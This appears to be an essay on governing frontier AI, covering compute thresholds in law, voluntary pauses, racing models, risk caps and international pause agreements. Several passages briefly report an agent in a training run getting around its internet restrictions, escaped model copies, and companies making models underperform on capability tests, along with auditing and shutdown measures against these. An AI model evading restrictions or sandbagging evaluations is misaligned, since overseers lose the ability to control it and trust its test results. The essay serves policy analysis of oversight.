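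The benefit may arrive late, though, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one, the attacker is almost certain to get in. If defenders fix 90 of the flaws, the attacker still has a 65 percent chance of getting in, and that chance drops to 10 percent only when a single flaw is left. New software also brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep fixing them.

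Slow diffusion is a disadvantage in cyber defense. A hospital may take months to install a patch, while an attacker doesn't need approval from a regulator or a purchasing department. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for giving trusted defenders advanced models before attackers use AI at scale. OpenAI sells such models, so it isn't neutral, but the urgency is plausible because open models lag only a short time behind the leading closed ones.

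Measures other than software patches would also help prevent an irreversible loss of control. Cloud companies could check who rents large numbers of chips, which would make it harder for escaped copies of a model to find somewhere to run. Governments could rehearse shutting down a data centre that its owner no longer controls. Neither measure requires alignment to be solved, and both would work against open models as well as closed ones.

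However, defensive AI can add to the gradual risk. If a power company needs AI to keep attackers out of its network, it can't switch the AI off without exposing the network. To do without the AI, it would need staff who can run the grid by hand, and it would have to keep paying and training them even during years when the AI does the job better.

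## Compute limits, capability triggers and risk ceilings in policy

Safety research and limits on deployment protect people only where developers adopt them, whereas a law could require safeguards from every developer in a country, including the least careful. Another objection to the hazard argument is that governments can use such laws to hold the danger down even if compute keeps growing. Their success depends partly on what the rules limit. Regulators can count computing operations fairly easily, but the count is a poor proxy for danger. A rule that limited the hazard directly would be better aimed, but nobody can measure it.

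### Compute thresholds in law

Three laws use training compute to decide which models they cover:

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents |
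| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with a similar revenue test | Similar to California's |

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). All three impose duties on developers of large models but don't limit how much compute they may use. They therefore lower the hazard only as far as those duties change what developers do.

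The arguments for using compute thresholds as a first filter are mostly practical. Thresholds can apply before there is a model to test. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs far more than a university or small company can usually spend, so a threshold at that level exempts them from the paperwork.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker is much more critical, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods often let a small model outperform a much larger one from a year or two earlier, and a training threshold doesn't count computation at run time. She prefers thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with other measures of risk.

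GPT-5 supports her criticism, since it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was better at many useful tasks. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach a given capability, so the law would eventually miss some dangerous ones. It would also cover models that are far behind the frontier. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations will go from the frontier to a twenty-fifth of the largest run in two years.

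A moving threshold solves this only if regulators know which way to move it. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the threshold should fall as fast as algorithms improve, perhaps threefold a year, to keep covering it, but if a model is dangerous only when it is more capable than the models defenders use, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Compute thresholds work best for identifying the few developers worth watching, and California's revenue test helps with that.

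### Capability triggers and company promises

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. Companies already have such triggers in their own policies. A law would prevent a company from dropping a trigger that became inconvenient, and would apply the same trigger to its rivals. It could also let someone outside the company decide whether a model has met the trigger.

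In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This position is defensible for a company that considers its rivals less careful, but the promise would have been most useful in a close race, when developers have the least time for safety work.

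SB 53 goes part of the way towards a legal trigger, because it requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. But the developer writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The state could therefore penalize a company for secretly breaking a promise to pause, but not for openly withdrawing the promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold.

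Legal triggers give companies a reason to make models do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. A legal trigger also has to specify the standard of proof. OpenAI acted in August 2026 when it could no longer rule out that a model was at its Critical level, and a law that required proof would have let it continue for longer.

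Companies voluntarily paused some work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

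OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. This pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company gave no end date and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It had announced GPT-6 Cyber by 5 November, but we can't infer from this when training resumed.

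These pauses show that a frontier company can stop some of its work at short notice without a law requiring it. But the companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and the pauses with known lengths lasted only weeks. The pauses were mainly for fixing security problems, not for giving safety research time to catch up. METR's data from Anthropic, which run to late October, still show Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before.

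### Why one company's restraint does little

Competition may explain why companies don't slow down for longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize in the takeoff scenario Gan uses to study pauses. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three.

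A company in this race accepts another month's delay only if it would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule for all three companies, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay. Of the 0.083, 0.0025 reflects the cost of waiting for income, 0.005 comes from each company ignoring the losses a catastrophe would cause the other two, and 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize.

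The companies therefore finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability is 6 percent. Capability research continues under this rule even though it gets only 0.06 percent of compute, because compute doubles every six months in the model. By month 69, compute has grown about 2,900-fold, and 0.06 percent of it is more than a company's entire compute at the start.

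If one company adopts that share alone, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one under the common rule. If the prize is small compared with what the companies would earn anyway, rivals may even respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

These results don't show that competition drives real companies, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a much smaller reduction in percentage points. The model is more useful for showing why a company that truly wants everyone to slow down might still refuse to go first.

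The model also implies that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would probably publish late and leave things out. Publication would also help foreign developers, whom the model doesn't include.

### The White House accord

The US government chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that each company promises four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that follows problems until they are solved.

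The accord is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing. The accord also sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That fits the vice president's stated preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, which Robles (2026) reported the same day in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

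In Gan's model, the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speeding up as before. If audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the companies would feel safer and put 75 percent into capability research instead of 50. The probability of catastrophe would therefore fall only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 percent.

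This probably undervalues good audits, because the model doesn't account for mistakes. An outside auditor with access to OpenAI's alerts in June might have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The companies will decide whether auditors under the accord get such access.

The accord mentions that its measures could become law. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force's stated purpose includes keeping America in the lead, so it may be reluctant to recommend a slowdown.

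Enforcement in 2026 came mostly after something had gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was already investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The EU AI Act's original timetable let the European Commission start fining providers of general-purpose models in August. Lawsuits and fines can make companies more careful about failures that people recover from, but no one could be sued or fined after an irreversible loss of control, so a rule against that has to work in advance.

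### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project published its proposals in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The proposals are tentative, and the numbers in them are examples:

| Option | Example | What auditors check | A weakness |
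|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Companies can prepare data and ideas for when it ends |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its compute | Most of the extra time comes at lower capability levels |
| Older models for research | AI research uses only models at least nine months old | Which models help with research | Auditors have to recognise AI research |
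| Risk cap | 1% existential risk per company per month | How dangerous the company's operations are | The estimates are subjective |

The forecasters would start with the pause because it needs the least preparation, then move to either minimum shares or older models, and eventually to the risk cap. They are confident that aggressive pacing would be good by the time AI can fully automate coding, but they disagree about whether it should begin now.

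Companies required to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research could label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the work. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use, so it would have little reason to cheat. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to real models. The project suggests starting at 5 percent and raising the share if the research proves useful.

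Requiring companies to use older models for AI research would have more effect if AI were greatly speeding up its own development, so anyone who doubts that this will happen should expect the rule to be only a small burden. The public would also get new models before the companies used them for this research, so the first exposure to a new ability would no longer happen in private.

The options also differ in when they slow progress. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff, when AI can help with alignment and governance. A limit on older models provides more of its delay in that period than fixed shares of compute do. But late delay means living longer with very dangerous models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests the options under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lower the probability of catastrophe under all ten,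 by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a limit on older models ranges from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase, and that of a ceiling on monthly hazard from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase.

Delaying late works well in that model if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves, or if the danger continues after the takeoff. Otherwise the extra exposure can outweigh the learning. A government that doesn't know whether either condition holds has some reason to prefer minimum shares, even though a well-run cap could do better.

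A common objection to the pause is that it would leave a compute overhang, which companies could use to catch up suddenly when research resumes. Using the chips to serve customers keeps them in use but doesn't prevent companies from switching them back to research later, so a pause needs a rule for the restart. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to an eighth of compute after a year's pause would prevent a sudden catch-up.

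### What a monthly risk cap allows

A cap on each company's monthly risk doesn't limit the total. If three companies each run a risk of 1 percent a month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard is

$$3 \times 0.01 \times 18 = 0.54,$$

and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-0.54}$, or 42 percent. Over 30 months it is 59 percent, so companies that slow down to stay under the cap could end up running more risk in total. A fourth company would raise the 30-month figure to 70 percent, even if all four obeyed the rule.

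Companies wouldn't necessarily run as much risk as the ceiling allows. In one of Gan's simulated plans, the ceiling permits a 77 percent probability of catastrophe over 30 months, but the plan's probability is only 8 percent because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator can't guarantee this lower risk just by setting the ceiling, because it depends on how the companies behave.

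A limit on cumulative hazard would cap total risk directly. To keep the probability of catastrophe below 10 percent, cumulative hazard has to stay below 0.105. Divided equally among three companies over 30 months, that is about 0.12 percent per company per month. A cumulative limit would also reward safety research that reduces risk later, which the AI Futures Project worries a monthly cap may not do. On its own, however, a cumulative limit would let a company use its whole allowance on one reckless training run. A company that had used up its allowance might also have to shut down its existing models, because their state hazard would continue.

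The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk by the standards of aviation. That is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures, and an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash. If each of three companies met the aviation standard for 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be about 1 in 15,000. The forecasters chose 1 percent a month because they doubt that a much safer path is compatible with staying ahead of China.

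Aviation regulators can also check their estimates against records of failures. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the AI risk is below 1 percent a month would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, or more than eight years for three companies. The assessors would therefore have to rely on judgement. Under the proposal, they would have the same access as employees and would forecast the risk for a coming period. Their forecasts would then be combined in a weighted average.

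The method of averaging could easily determine whether a company passes. Suppose three assessors put its monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent. The ordinary average is 1.9 percent, so the company fails. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use because it gives extreme answers less weight, is 0.6 percent, so the company passes. Companies would also press for lenient assessors.

Governments could also abuse a risk cap. An official who wanted to punish one company could pressure the assessors to rate it as dangerous, and bias in their judgement would be very hard to prove. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious disadvantage of a risk cap. Minimum shares of compute treat all companies alike, and cheating on them leaves clearer evidence. Publishing the assessors' reasons and using the same assessors for every company would help, but a government that decides who may train the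 strongest models would still have a great deal of power.

### Promising both safety and speed

Governments may also want to promise that a slowdown won't last long enough for a rival to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on the hazard and a 12-month limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, so it can last up to 30 months with the delay.

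The hardest model to keep under the ceiling is the last one. With no safety knowledge at all, merely having it in the world would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to cause a catastrophe within about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling, so the number of halvings needed is

$$\frac{\ln 57}{\ln 2} \approx 5.8.$$

If companies put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so the safety work takes at least 17.2 months. The work can fit into 30 months only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as he assumes. Below that level, no rule can meet both promises.

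The productivity needed is higher than 0.57 times the assumed value, because that figure leaves no compute for developing the models. Gan describes a plan that works if the productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. Companies spend a year only on safety research, then repeat the original development path with a small part of their larger stock of compute and use the rest for more safety research. Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. Between 0.57 and 0.69, his results don't show whether any plan would work.

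The AI Futures Project's example ceiling of 1 percent per company is stricter than this one. By the same calculation, meeting it would require at least 19.3 months of safety research and a productivity of 0.64. If the last model were a tenth as dangerous, meeting Gan's ceiling would require 7.4 months and a productivity of 0.25. The time needed therefore changes by a little over half if the estimate of the danger is off by a factor of ten, but tenfold if the productivity of safety research is misjudged by as much.

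All these figures assume that early safety knowledge keeps protecting later models. If half of it is lost by the end of the takeoff, the plan requires safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The scenario's other inputs, including the productivity of safety research, are also judgements.

If safety research is less productive than expected, a risk ceiling keeps the danger at the permitted level but delays development, whereas a limit on compute that sets minimum shares lets development finish on schedule with more danger than expected. Gan's ceiling delays development by 12 months under his assumptions, by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government under pressure from a rival might well abandon the ceiling before the delay ended.

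### When another country keeps going

China is the rival that American policymakers usually have in mind. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods, and they would have nothing new to copy. Weak security at American companies also reduces the benefit of racing, since China could steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it.

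Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. He finds that some domestic rules raise global risk if the follower keeps racing:

| What the leading country does | Global probability if the first to finish ends the danger | If both countries' risks continue until each finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
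| Limits capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Sets a ceiling on monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |
| Uses older models for research | 87% | 97% |

The ceiling and the limit on older models make the leading country's own development safer. But they slow it most near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous levels with less safety knowledge. A 12-month pause at the start uses up almost all of the leader's lead, but models are much less dangerous at that point, and the leader restarts with the extra compute it has built up.

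The first column of results rests on the very favourable assumption that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both, for example by defending the world against the other's AI. Without that assumption, restraint by the leader alone achieves much less, and only an agreement that includes the follower or improves its safety research can greatly lower the risk. Neither version of the model supports the idea that domestic restraint is pointless, but the kind of restraint a country chooses matters.

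If both countries agree to pause, each has to worry that the other will secretly continue. At the start, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader time to notice and restart. But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause. After a year, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, even though the visible gap between their models hasn't changed.

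Gan works out when this makes the agreement fail. In his example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A cheat who gets caught in time ends up in the race. If $p$ is the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay when

$$3.2(1-p) + 1.0\,p \le 2.5,$$

which requires $p$ to be at least 32 percent. The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring this takes. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. With the monitoring costs Gan assumes, they can afford enough only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months. That stops being true 18.9 months into the pause.

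The date means little because the payoffs and costs are invented. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and an agreement would never work at the assumed cost. Requiring equal safety research from both countries makes the agreement more valuable and extends it to month 25.5.

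In this example, a 32 percent chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. Countries with so much at stake would probably insist on a higher chance of detection, which would require more monitoring and might end the agreement sooner.

The time to respond is shrinking because compute is growing, so an agreement that also stopped countries from adding chips would keep that time from shrinking further. Countries would also have less accumulated compute to race with if the agreement collapsed. But the agreement would be much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to count chips and search for hidden data centres as well as check what the known ones were doing, and companies would lose the growth in computing capacity that makes a pause easier for them to accept.
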